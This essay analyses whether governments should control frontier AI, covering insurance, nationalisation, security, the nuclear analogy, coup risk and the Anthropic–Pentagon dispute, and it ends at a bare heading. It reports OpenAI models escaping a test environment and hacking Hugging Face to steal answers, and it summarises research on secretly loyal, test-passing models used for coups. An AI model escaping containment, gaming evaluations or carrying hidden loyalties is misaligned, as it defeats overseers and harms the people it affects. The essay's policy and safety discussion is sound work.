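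- Society's expected loss is 1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion.
- The developer's expected loss is 1/1,000 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion.

Now suppose that a safety programme would halve the risk at a cost of $2 billion. It would save society $5 billion in expectation, more than it costs, but would save the developer only $0.25 billion, so a developer that cared only about profit would not pay for it. It would also release models that it should hold back. If a release earned it $3 billion, its expected gain would be $2.5 billion, while society's expected loss would be $7 billion (counting the profit as the only benefit). Shavell (2005) shows more generally that people whose assets are smaller than the potential harm engage in the harmful activity too often and take too little care when they do.

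In this example the developer takes account of only 5% of the harm, which is its assets divided by the total harm. That share is the same whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million, so people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree that the incentive is too weak. They do have to agree that a catastrophe could cause more than $500 billion in harm, because the developer has enough assets to pay for anything smaller. Known losses are much smaller. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy, and a solar company that sued Google, saying that false AI-generated claims had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Incidents appear to be getting rarer relative to use, while the worst ones appear to be getting more expensive. Ordinary lawsuits can deal with losses of this size, so the argument applies only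 to disasters that have not yet happened.

Compulsory insurance would in principle correct the incentive. A fair premium for the full $10 trillion would be $10 billion, and the safety programme would then save the developer $5 billion. No developer would buy this insurance voluntarily, because $9.5 billion of the premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on other people. Shavell explained the problem in *The judgment proof problem* (1986), and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that the law would have to require insurance for frontier AI.

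However, insurers could not supply it on this scale. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among the conditions for insuring a risk, and the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together hold less than $1 trillion, compared with the $10 trillion loss in the example. The American nuclear industry has a partial solution, in which each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all reactors contribute to a shared fund that brings the total to about $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any further loss. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends this system as a precedent for AI because insurers with money at stake study the risk and press for safer designs. But he does not think it can fully replace regulation, and $16 billion would cover less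 than 0.2% of the loss in the example.

Giving the decision to a government is problematic because governments cannot pay for the worst disasters either. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes the state as insurer of last resort but concedes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against threats to humanity's existence. An official who approves a dangerous model may also face no personal penalty beyond losing their job.

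The reply is that a government only has to consider the whole loss when it decides, even if it could never pay for it, and that the voters who would suffer the loss can press it to do so. This is reasonable in theory, but governments prepared badly for a pandemic that experts had warned about for years. The argument gives fairly convincing grounds to think that developers have too little financial reason to be careful, but much weaker grounds to think that officials would choose the right level of care.

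This argument supports compulsory insurance, minimum assets, mandatory testing and a power to delay releases. Government ownership might make the problem worse, because a federal laboratory would have no shareholders with money at risk, and American law limits when people can sue the government for negligence.

### The employees' letter

The calculation above leaves out competition, which puts a developer that is careful alone at a disadvantage. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, centres on this problem. It says that developers may be close to automating AI research, that society may need "the option to buy time", and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

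A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed the letter, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

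These people know more than outsiders about how fast the technology is moving, and many of them would profit from moving faster, so their concern is good evidence that the danger is real, though weaker evidence for any particular kind of control. The letter's cautious wording attracted people with very different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but opposes stopping. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wants democratic processes to set the pace and thinks this will require developers to disclose much more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

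### Concentrated private power

1. Very capable AI could give the people who control it more economic and political power than elected governments can check.
2. A few companies, each run by a few people, are the closest to building it.
3. Nobody should hold power on that scale without public control.
4. Therefore governments should be able to limit these companies' power or take it over.

Competition may already prevent any company's chief executive from becoming powerful enough to dictate terms to a country, because rivals offer close substitutes. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former engineer at a frontier developer who writes as jhallard, puts the American lead over China at about seven months in early 2026 and observes that American developers overtook one another within weeks. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders,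 2026) calls the best models "basically commodities", with free alternatives a few months behind.

A supporter of the argument would answer that a few months could matter a lot once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Better coding models already help developers build their next models faster, as jhallard points out, so a small lead might grow. Even with competition, only four companies would be making the important decisions. The dispute depends mainly on whether leads widen or shrink as research becomes automated, and so far rivals have kept up well enough that the objection is serious.

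This argument comes closest to supporting public ownership, but it also supports breaking up companies or founding a public competitor. It counts against merging every developer into a single national project, because that would concentrate more power in a government that already controls the army and police.

Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders, a data scientist, want public ownership only if OpenAI and Anthropic fail financially. They would then split each company in two. Research and product development would go to institutions like the US national laboratories, under congressional oversight, while regulated utilities, some of them locally owned, would run the computing. The public could have open models that served democratic values and were not funded by advertisers. Investors and executives would get no large payout, and researchers who stayed would earn civil service pay.

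Their condition has not been met. If the companies did fail because free models were nearly as good as theirs, the government would be rescuing something the public could largely get elsewhere. It would gain two exceptionally skilled teams, but a steep pay cut would make them hard to keep. The proposal makes a stronger case for publicly funded AI research, which Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have, than for buying these two companies.

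Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to nationalize AI companies rather than wait for the market. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), published on 30 October, he argued that a few untrustworthy "oligarchs" control a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, and he answered them on 2 November in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He considers the matter "a sovereignty question", wants the owners to get nothing, and names the Defense Production Act as the law to use. He also hopes to make the American left more comfortable with taking industries away from their owners.

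Ackerman's best evidence comes from the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and kept working there. Ackerman is less fair to Anthropic's draft bill, which he reads as permission for a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. The figure was a threshold for blocking a model's release, which does not by itself make smaller harms lawful. His legal plan is weaker still, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and confiscation without payment would probably need a constitutional amendment.

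A milder response to private power is for the public to own shares in AI companies. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). By July, Sam Altman had reportedly suggested a 5% public stake in each leading developer (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Like the government's Intel shares, a 5% stake would do little to limit the companies' power.

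### National security

1. Advanced AI is becoming decisive in war, espionage and cyberattacks.
2. A government is responsible for defence and cannot leave the command of decisive weapons to private citizens.
3. Companies cannot by themselves protect such systems from theft by foreign states.
4. Therefore the government should control how developers guard their most capable systems and who may use them.

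A government that seized an AI developer might ruin what it wanted to control. In jhallard's invented scenario about coercion, officials first force a company to hand over a model, which is out of date within months. They then make the company remove the model's refusals to help with certain military tasks. A few senior researchers resign, teams reorganise, work slows and investors lose confidence. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats, and ends up controlling a developer that is no longer at the frontier. In this account, the scarce resource is the knowledge in researchers' heads. Many researchers are rich enough to leave, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a rival. Meta hired top researchers with enormous pay packages and, when jhallard wrote, had still not caught up.

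But in this scenario only one company is unwilling, and its staff and customers can move to rivals. If the government brought in all the leading developers at once, researchers would have fewer places to go, and in a war many might stay because they believed in the cause, as physicists did in the 1940s. A government can also protect model weights and obtain early access without managing any research, so the objection is fairly weak against security rules, though strong against seizure.

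The argument best supports security standards, staff vetting, export controls and priority access for the armed forces. It could support a government-run project in an emergency. It is also the only one of the four arguments that supports secrecy, which conflicts with the disclosure that legitimacy requires.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in 2024 for a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that such a project would be running by 2027 or 2028. He thought security alone made it necessary, since China could otherwise steal the methods and the model weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) raises the same concern and concludes that Chinese spies have almost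 certainly penetrated every frontier developer.

Aschenbrenner also warned that the chief executive of a private company with superintelligent AI might be able to overthrow the government. He preferred to rely on courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have long restrained the American state. He has a financial interest in rapid AI progress because he runs a hedge fund that Fortune (2025) valued at $1.5 billion. This gives him a reason to predict such progress, though not obviously a reason to predict a government takeover of AI.

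His forecast had three parts, which can now be checked provisionally. He first expected frightening demonstrations, possibly including AI that hacked critical systems by itself. Alarm in Washington would follow around 2026 or 2027. The leading developers would then merge, with trillions of dollars from Congress and a core research team in a secure location. The demonstrations came roughly on time, and Washington became more involved. The Cairo Review describes a June executive order that invites developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, and cites reports that the National Security Agency uses Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

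By December 2026 there was no merger, appropriation or secure site. The Super Intelligence Force might look like the beginning of a national project, but it has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so he may still be right. He also allowed for looser arrangements like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, and if those count, a few more defence contracts might fulfil his prediction.

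Some executives have taken the possibility of nationalisation seriously. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Altman has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think nationalisation very likely on the current path.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner's model for state control of AI was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. He asks readers to imagine Uber improvising the bomb instead. The comparison helps in thinking about what a government could control, but frontier AI lacks most of the features that made the wartime project easy for the state to control.

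| | The atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The whole project was a state secret | Developers guard their best methods but sell access to their models, and some rivals publish weights |
| Scarce resources | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, electricity and skilled researchers |
| Funding | About $2 billion from the US government | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly private |
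| Users | One government | Governments, businesses and hundreds of millions of people |

When Congress made fissile material a government monopoly in 1946, it affected very few owners, because the government had paid for the atomic bomb factories and almost nobody else could make the material. A similar law for frontier AI would take away products that people already use and property that investors have already paid for.

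Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical objects that officials can count, and only a few factories can make the best ones. Weights, by contrast, are files. A thief can copy them without removing the original, and no government can recall them once a company has published them. The comparison therefore supports controls on chips and better protection for unpublished weights much more than it supports a state monopoly on AI research.

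Secrets leaked even from the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. State control may make theft harder, but Aschenbrenner is too confident if he thinks it would keep a rival years behind. The project also gives little support to the idea that control requires state management, because private contractors built and ran much of it. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

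Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. His chips run video games and medical imaging, and he recommends them to his family, but he "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody", according to the Cairo Review. Huang would lose money if governments treated the chips like uranium, but he is right that most uses are harmless. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer instead compares AI with earlier information technologies and observes that each brought calls for central control. That comparison has a weakness, because an AI system has broken out of a test and hacked another company, which no earlier information technology did.

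The Cairo Review warns that when American executives compare their products to nuclear weapons, officials in Beijing may conclude that Washington is running a weapons programme through private companies. China would then have a reason to tighten control over its own developers, and American officials could cite that as grounds for doing the same.

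## Why government control may itself be dangerous

A government that can stop a dangerous AI system may also abuse its power over AI or use it badly. Some critics of state control oppose special rules for AI altogether. Others want strict rules but fear a state that uses or owns the most capable systems, and their fears are harder to answer.

### Abuse of power

Politicians can exempt the state from laws that bind everyone else, and in an emergency they can suspend basic liberties. GIS Reports' *The many dangers of AI in state hands* argues that this makes AI especially open to abuse by governments. Police could mark people as likely criminals before they had done anything, officials could smear opponents with fabricated videos, and a ministry could use a personal score to decide who may have a bank account. State control might also grow through services that people like. A chatbot that helps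 with tax returns could, for convenience, get access to all of a user's accounts and then deduct the tax automatically.

Most of this is a forecast, and the article's comparison with China is imprecise. Chinese social credit is a patchwork of blacklists and compliance records for matters such as unpaid court debts, and does not give each citizen a single score. Predictive policing does exist, as the Durham program shows, but Durham's police did not need power over an AI developer to use it. The power to block a model does not give a regulator cameras or police records. Fear of surveillance is therefore a reason to limit how the state uses AI, but has little bearing on whether the state should be able to stop a model's release.

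An official with a veto over AI systems could also abuse it by pressing a developer to change a chatbot's political answers. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, recalls that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the US communications regulator, threatened to revoke broadcasting licences because he disliked coverage of the Iran war. A statute can make such abuse harder by limiting refusals to specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and by requiring reasons that a court can review.

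### Coups that need few helpers

The gravest abuse would be a seizure of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI would remove an obstacle that would-be dictators have always faced:

1. A leader who wants to take or keep power illegally needs many people to carry out the plan, including soldiers, police and officials.
2. These people can refuse, warn others or change sides, and a leader who expects them to may never try.
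3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work, from flying drones to watching the population and running ministries.
4. Whoever controls the AI could make it obey one person.
5. The leader would then no longer need many people's cooperation, and a check that can work even when the law fails would disappear.

A government's power can be limited by its reliance on people to carry out orders. On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders slowly or half-heartedly, and within hours the legislators had met and voted to end martial law. Drones that followed the president's orders exactly might have kept the legislators out.

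Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways to get such obedience or do without it. A head of state could openly replace personnel with AI systems loyal to the office-holder. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, pass every test, and act on that loyalty only after the army had deployed it. Or a small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist. Company executives are at least as well placed as politicians to do the second and third, so the paper's warning applies to anyone with concentrated control of AI.

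The safeguards it recommends apply to both companies and governments:

- Developers should set rules against using AI to seize power, and build systems that refuse to help, even if the request comes from the top.
- Auditors should examine models for secret loyalties, and security teams should stop insiders from tampering with them.
- Developers should share their most capable systems with several parties, so that no small group has them to itself.
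- Governments should adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI and watch frontier developers more closely.
- Governments should buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model cannot control everything.

A machine that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better check than frightened conscripts. But it would have to recognise an illegal order during a crisis, when the leader would insist that the order was lawful, as Yoon did. A government that could make a developer change its model could also order the company to remove the rule that protects the public from the government. The risk of a coup is therefore a reason to inspect developers, but also a strong reason not to give any one office control over how every model behaves.

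Its third step is the weakest today. AI agents can do much office work, but holding a city still takes people on the ground. Surveillance and administration could be automated much earlier than infantry, in which case a leader would have to persuade fewer people, but still some.

### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise without anyone plotting it. Governments serve their citizens partly because voters can remove them, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. This need gave states a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces content.

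If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and machines could replace many police officers, soldiers and administrators. A government would then lose much less by neglecting its people, who could no longer put pressure on it by striking or revolting. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI to recommend new laws, draft them and interpret existing ones, and few citizens could follow the process well enough to object.

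Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Saudi Arabia, for example, does not tax its citizens' wages and has no elected national legislature. Norway also has a lot of oil but remains one of the world's most democratic countries, most likely because it had a strong parliament and courts before it found the oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on taxing its citizens, at least if the institutions come first. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff it, whereas the state that Kulveit and colleagues imagine would not need its citizens even for that.

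Public ownership of AI might make the problem worse. According to Khanna, the economists Baig and Annett, who want to nationalise parts of the industry, suggest that the public should receive a dividend from it. This would protect people's incomes after they lost their jobs. But citizens would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". The state corrects a failure of the economy, but the outcome then depends on the state continuing to serve the public. People could therefore have very little control over their government even if it controlled every AI system in the country.

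One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that the vote may be enough to protect people even if the state no longer needs them as workers or soldiers. Pensioners do little paid work and do not serve in armies, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a society that still needs workers, including the pensioners' own children. Nobody can settle the question from history, because no state has yet managed without its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on a technical forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. Progress has not stopped so far, so the political assumption that the vote would not be enough seems more doubtful.

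Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy and of lawmaking AI carries out, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They also suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for the whole problem. Most of these measures would need a state to enact them, so citizens would have to press for them while the government still had reasons to listen.

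### Whether officials know enough

A government with good intentions may still lack the knowledge to control AI well. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares American technology law to software that programmers have patched too often. The government relies on laws written for other industries and purposes instead of passing laws suited to new technologies, and each quick fix adds to the disorder. The use of export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, which also cut off American customers, fits this description.

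Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rework the existing rules and create a new expert agency. The agency would struggle to match developers' salaries, but its staff would need only to judge the evidence developers gave them, as drug regulators do with clinical trials they did not run. They would not need to be able to build a frontier model. Lack of competence is therefore a much stronger objection to government ownership, which would make officials responsible for the research itself, than to government review. It is still a partial objection to review, because a weak agency could approve a dangerous model and give everyone false confidence in it.

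### Lost innovation

Thierer opposes government control mainly because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. In a market, people find out as many firms try and most of them fail, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. Companies would put their effort into pleasing those officials, and the United States would lose the openness that, in Thierer's view, gives it an advantage over China. He would rather deal with the risks of AI through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

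The US government justified its golden share in US Steel on national security grounds, then used its influence to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with a similar share in an AI developer might well protect a data centre in an important electoral district.

But Thierer includes licensing and compulsory reviews among the evils of nationalisation, although both can exist without it. He credits the internet's success to a policy of leaving entrepreneurs free to experiment, but the internet also depended on the US Defense Department, which paid for the network it grew from. Above all, he counts slower progress purely as a loss, which it is for most products. Delaying AI would hold back useful work such as medical research, but someone who believes that the next frontier model could cause a catastrophe would accept some of that loss in return for time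 to make the model safe. Thierer's argument is strongest for people who think such a catastrophe very unlikely.

Khanna avoids some of this difficulty by asking what exactly a government would nationalise. He divides the industry into three layers:

- Frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, so the argument for state control is strongest here.
- Chips, power and data centres raise problems of supply, which export controls and testing standards can handle.
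- Applications, such as a delivery company's chatbot, carry little catastrophic risk and improve through competition.

Khanna thinks that, even for frontier models, state ownership would probably make AI safer but also slower and less capable, because bureaucracies reward caution. As referee, the state would also set up "sandboxes" in which companies could test new tools. His own country, Singapore, builds applications and relies on foreign investment, so it would lose a good deal from a state-dominated AI industry and gain hardly any extra safety.

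Khanna's claim that governments cannot control what has already leaked onto millions of laptops is less convincing, because the most capable models run in large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. He partly concedes this when he says the nuclear analogy has some merit for frontier models. His division into layers is still the most useful part of his case, because it lets a government be strict with a few developers and leave thousands of others alone.

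### Capture by the largest firms

A regulator can also end up favoring the strongest companies, a problem known as regulatory capture. Companies may ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, or the regulator may gradually come to see protecting the existing companies' health as its job.

David Sacks accuses Amodei of the first. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks wrote that the cost of compliance is largely fixed, so big developers "can absorb" it, especially if they sell a single family of models. A $20 million-a-year safety programme would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer earning $20 billion, but 20% from one earning $100 million. Sacks thinks such rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

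Amodei's rules would spare those businesses, but VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. If Congress extended the rules to these models, it would close a real gap but also make Sacks's objection much stronger.

Sacks offered an alternative in September, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, without an approval regime or a suspension of antitrust law that would let them "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He expected product liability and market pressure to discipline them. Liability works for ordinary harms, but developers could not pay the damages from the worst disasters. His advice is also hard to follow because antitrust law tends to forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so each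 company would have to act alone.

For the second kind of capture, Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to equate the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Jimmy Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided where American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the Board so thoroughly that the government should abolish it. Congress did, but it kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. Thierer's example is therefore good evidence against letting officials fix prices and keep out new competitors, but very little evidence against safety rules.

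### What the Atomic Energy Commission did

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which Thierer does not discuss, is a closer precedent. Like a government with full control of AI, it dealt with a technology that was both a weapon and a product. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) recounts that the Commission ran the government's near-monopoly on atomic energy from 1946, and that in 1954 Congress opened the field to private companies and gave the Commission three jobs: to make nuclear weapons, to promote a civilian industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards.

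The years of monopoly support Thierer's argument about innovation. The 1946 law kept technical information so secret that companies could do little with it, and in 1953 their representatives told Congress that they could make progress only if the restrictions were relaxed. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform draws the same lesson, calling the Commission a cautionary tale against nationalising AI. He argues in The Hill that it put weapons ahead of electricity that might have become almost free.

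The later history fits Erwin's account less well. When companies got access in 1954, few hurried to build reactors, because they were expensive, profits were far off and an accident was possible. The Commission tried to attract companies by subsidising research and offering to waive its usual fuel charges for seven years. Private caution was thus as much of an obstacle as the state had been, and the civilian industry grew with a great deal of public help.

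The Commission's promotion of nuclear power then interfered with safety. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's expert advisers reported that they didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Commission granted a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the builders could settle the open questions before the reactor needed a licence to operate. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the running reactor and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

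The Commission had competent advisers and did not follow their advice, so more expertise would not have solved the problem. It wanted the nuclear industry to succeed, so it judged the industry's plans leniently, and Walker does not describe it as overregulating. One commissioner, Willard Libby, feared in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would end nuclear power before it could develop.

de La Bruyère and Picarsic (2025) stress a different feature of the 1954 law, which is that it let business in but kept it under a single federal regulator. That is a fair description, and the arrangement resembles Khanna's referee. But this referee also had a team in the game. The Commission moved its regulatory staff away from its promotional staff in the early 1960s, first on paper and then into separate buildings, but both still answered to the same commissioners. In October 1974 a new law broke up the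 agency, as Wellock and Boyle recount in *Atomic Fission* (2025). Safety went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and development went to a separate body.

The precedent counts most strongly against letting a government own a frontier AI developer, depend on it for defence and also decide whether its models are safe. An independent safety agency that owned no developer and had no duty to promote AI would avoid the Commission's main fault.

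### Races between states

State control could also turn a commercial race into a military one. In 1953 Atomic Energy Commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union to build power stations. Walker attributes the 1954 law largely to fear of falling behind other countries, though forecasts showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity. If governments saw a race in power stations, they are even more likely to see one in AI, which has direct military uses.

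An opinion piece in Common Dreams against a Manhattan Project for AI adds that wartime secrecy suppressed atomic scientists' doubts. In July 1945, about 70 of them signed a petition urging restraint in the use of the bomb, but it never reached President Truman. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 could publish their letter under their own names, while staff on a classified national project might have risked prison for describing their concerns.

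However, companies are already racing, and they cannot sign treaties. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which no group of private manufacturers could have arranged. A government needs some power over its own developers before it can credibly promise another country that they will hold back. A legal power to limit training would be enough for this, and owning the developers would add little credibility.

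### Veto, use and ownership

The dangers vary with the kind of control, and so do the institutions that could contain them.

| Kind of control | Main danger | What could contain it | If those checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over training or release | Officials block models for political reasons or to protect favoured firms | Narrow legal grounds, published reasons, appeal to a court | Censorship of what models may say |
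| The state's own use of AI | Surveillance, propaganda, a coup with few helpers | Warrants, legislative inquiries, several suppliers, systems that refuse illegal orders | Rulers who need few people's consent |
| Ownership of developers | The owner also judges safety, and depends less on its citizens | A separate safety regulator, public accounts, elections | One group controls the models, their profits and the police |

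A veto is the safest of the three if companies can challenge officials in court, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designation, journalists can report the dispute, and voters can remove the government. None of these checks applies to China's approval of chatbots, because the Communist Party controls the courts and the press, and voters cannot remove it. People who live under such a government have good reason to want it to have less control over AI, even if that leaves developers with more freedom than is ideal.

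Some kinds of state control are unsafe even in countries with strong institutions, because they can weaken those institutions. A court can overturn a wrongful veto months later and repair most of the damage. It can do much less about a leader who already has obedient drones or a government that no longer depends on taxpayers. The case for a veto with judicial review is therefore fairly good in a working democracy. But the state's own use of AI needs firm limits set in advance, and state ownership needs a stronger justification than anyone has yet given.

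Even a separate regulator can lose its independence. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes how the White House in 2025 put the Commission's rule-making under the supervision of the president's budget office and told the Commission to license reactors faster. The White House also told it to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits, although both have an interest in quick approval of the reactors that could power AI data centres. The president's few executive orders began to reunite nuclear safety with nuclear promotion, which Congress had spent years separating.

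## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 American courts had to decide what a government may do to an AI developer that will not sell on its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to national security. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

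### The contract talks

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for the military than for the public. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

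These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

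Amodei defended the exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. That is an engineering judgement that a better model could change, but his objection to surveillance would apply to a better model too. He thought AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers, and a model could combine them into a file on everyone in a city, which might be lawful only because Congress had never considered it.

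Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

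Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

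### What the designation does

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government keep a company's products out of its systems, even when they are built into another contractor's products. Officials typically apply the label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, so there are two court cases.

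| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress drafted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Main safeguard | The secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | The company gets notice and a chance to respond, except in urgent cases |
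| Where the company sues | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity went much further than either kind of exclusion, and the government's lawyers later conceded that it had no statutory basis. While it stood, the ban led more than 100 businesses to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

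Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the armed forces would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that the company had used the negotiations for publicity. Two days later, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft of the contract.

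### Judge Lin's two rulings

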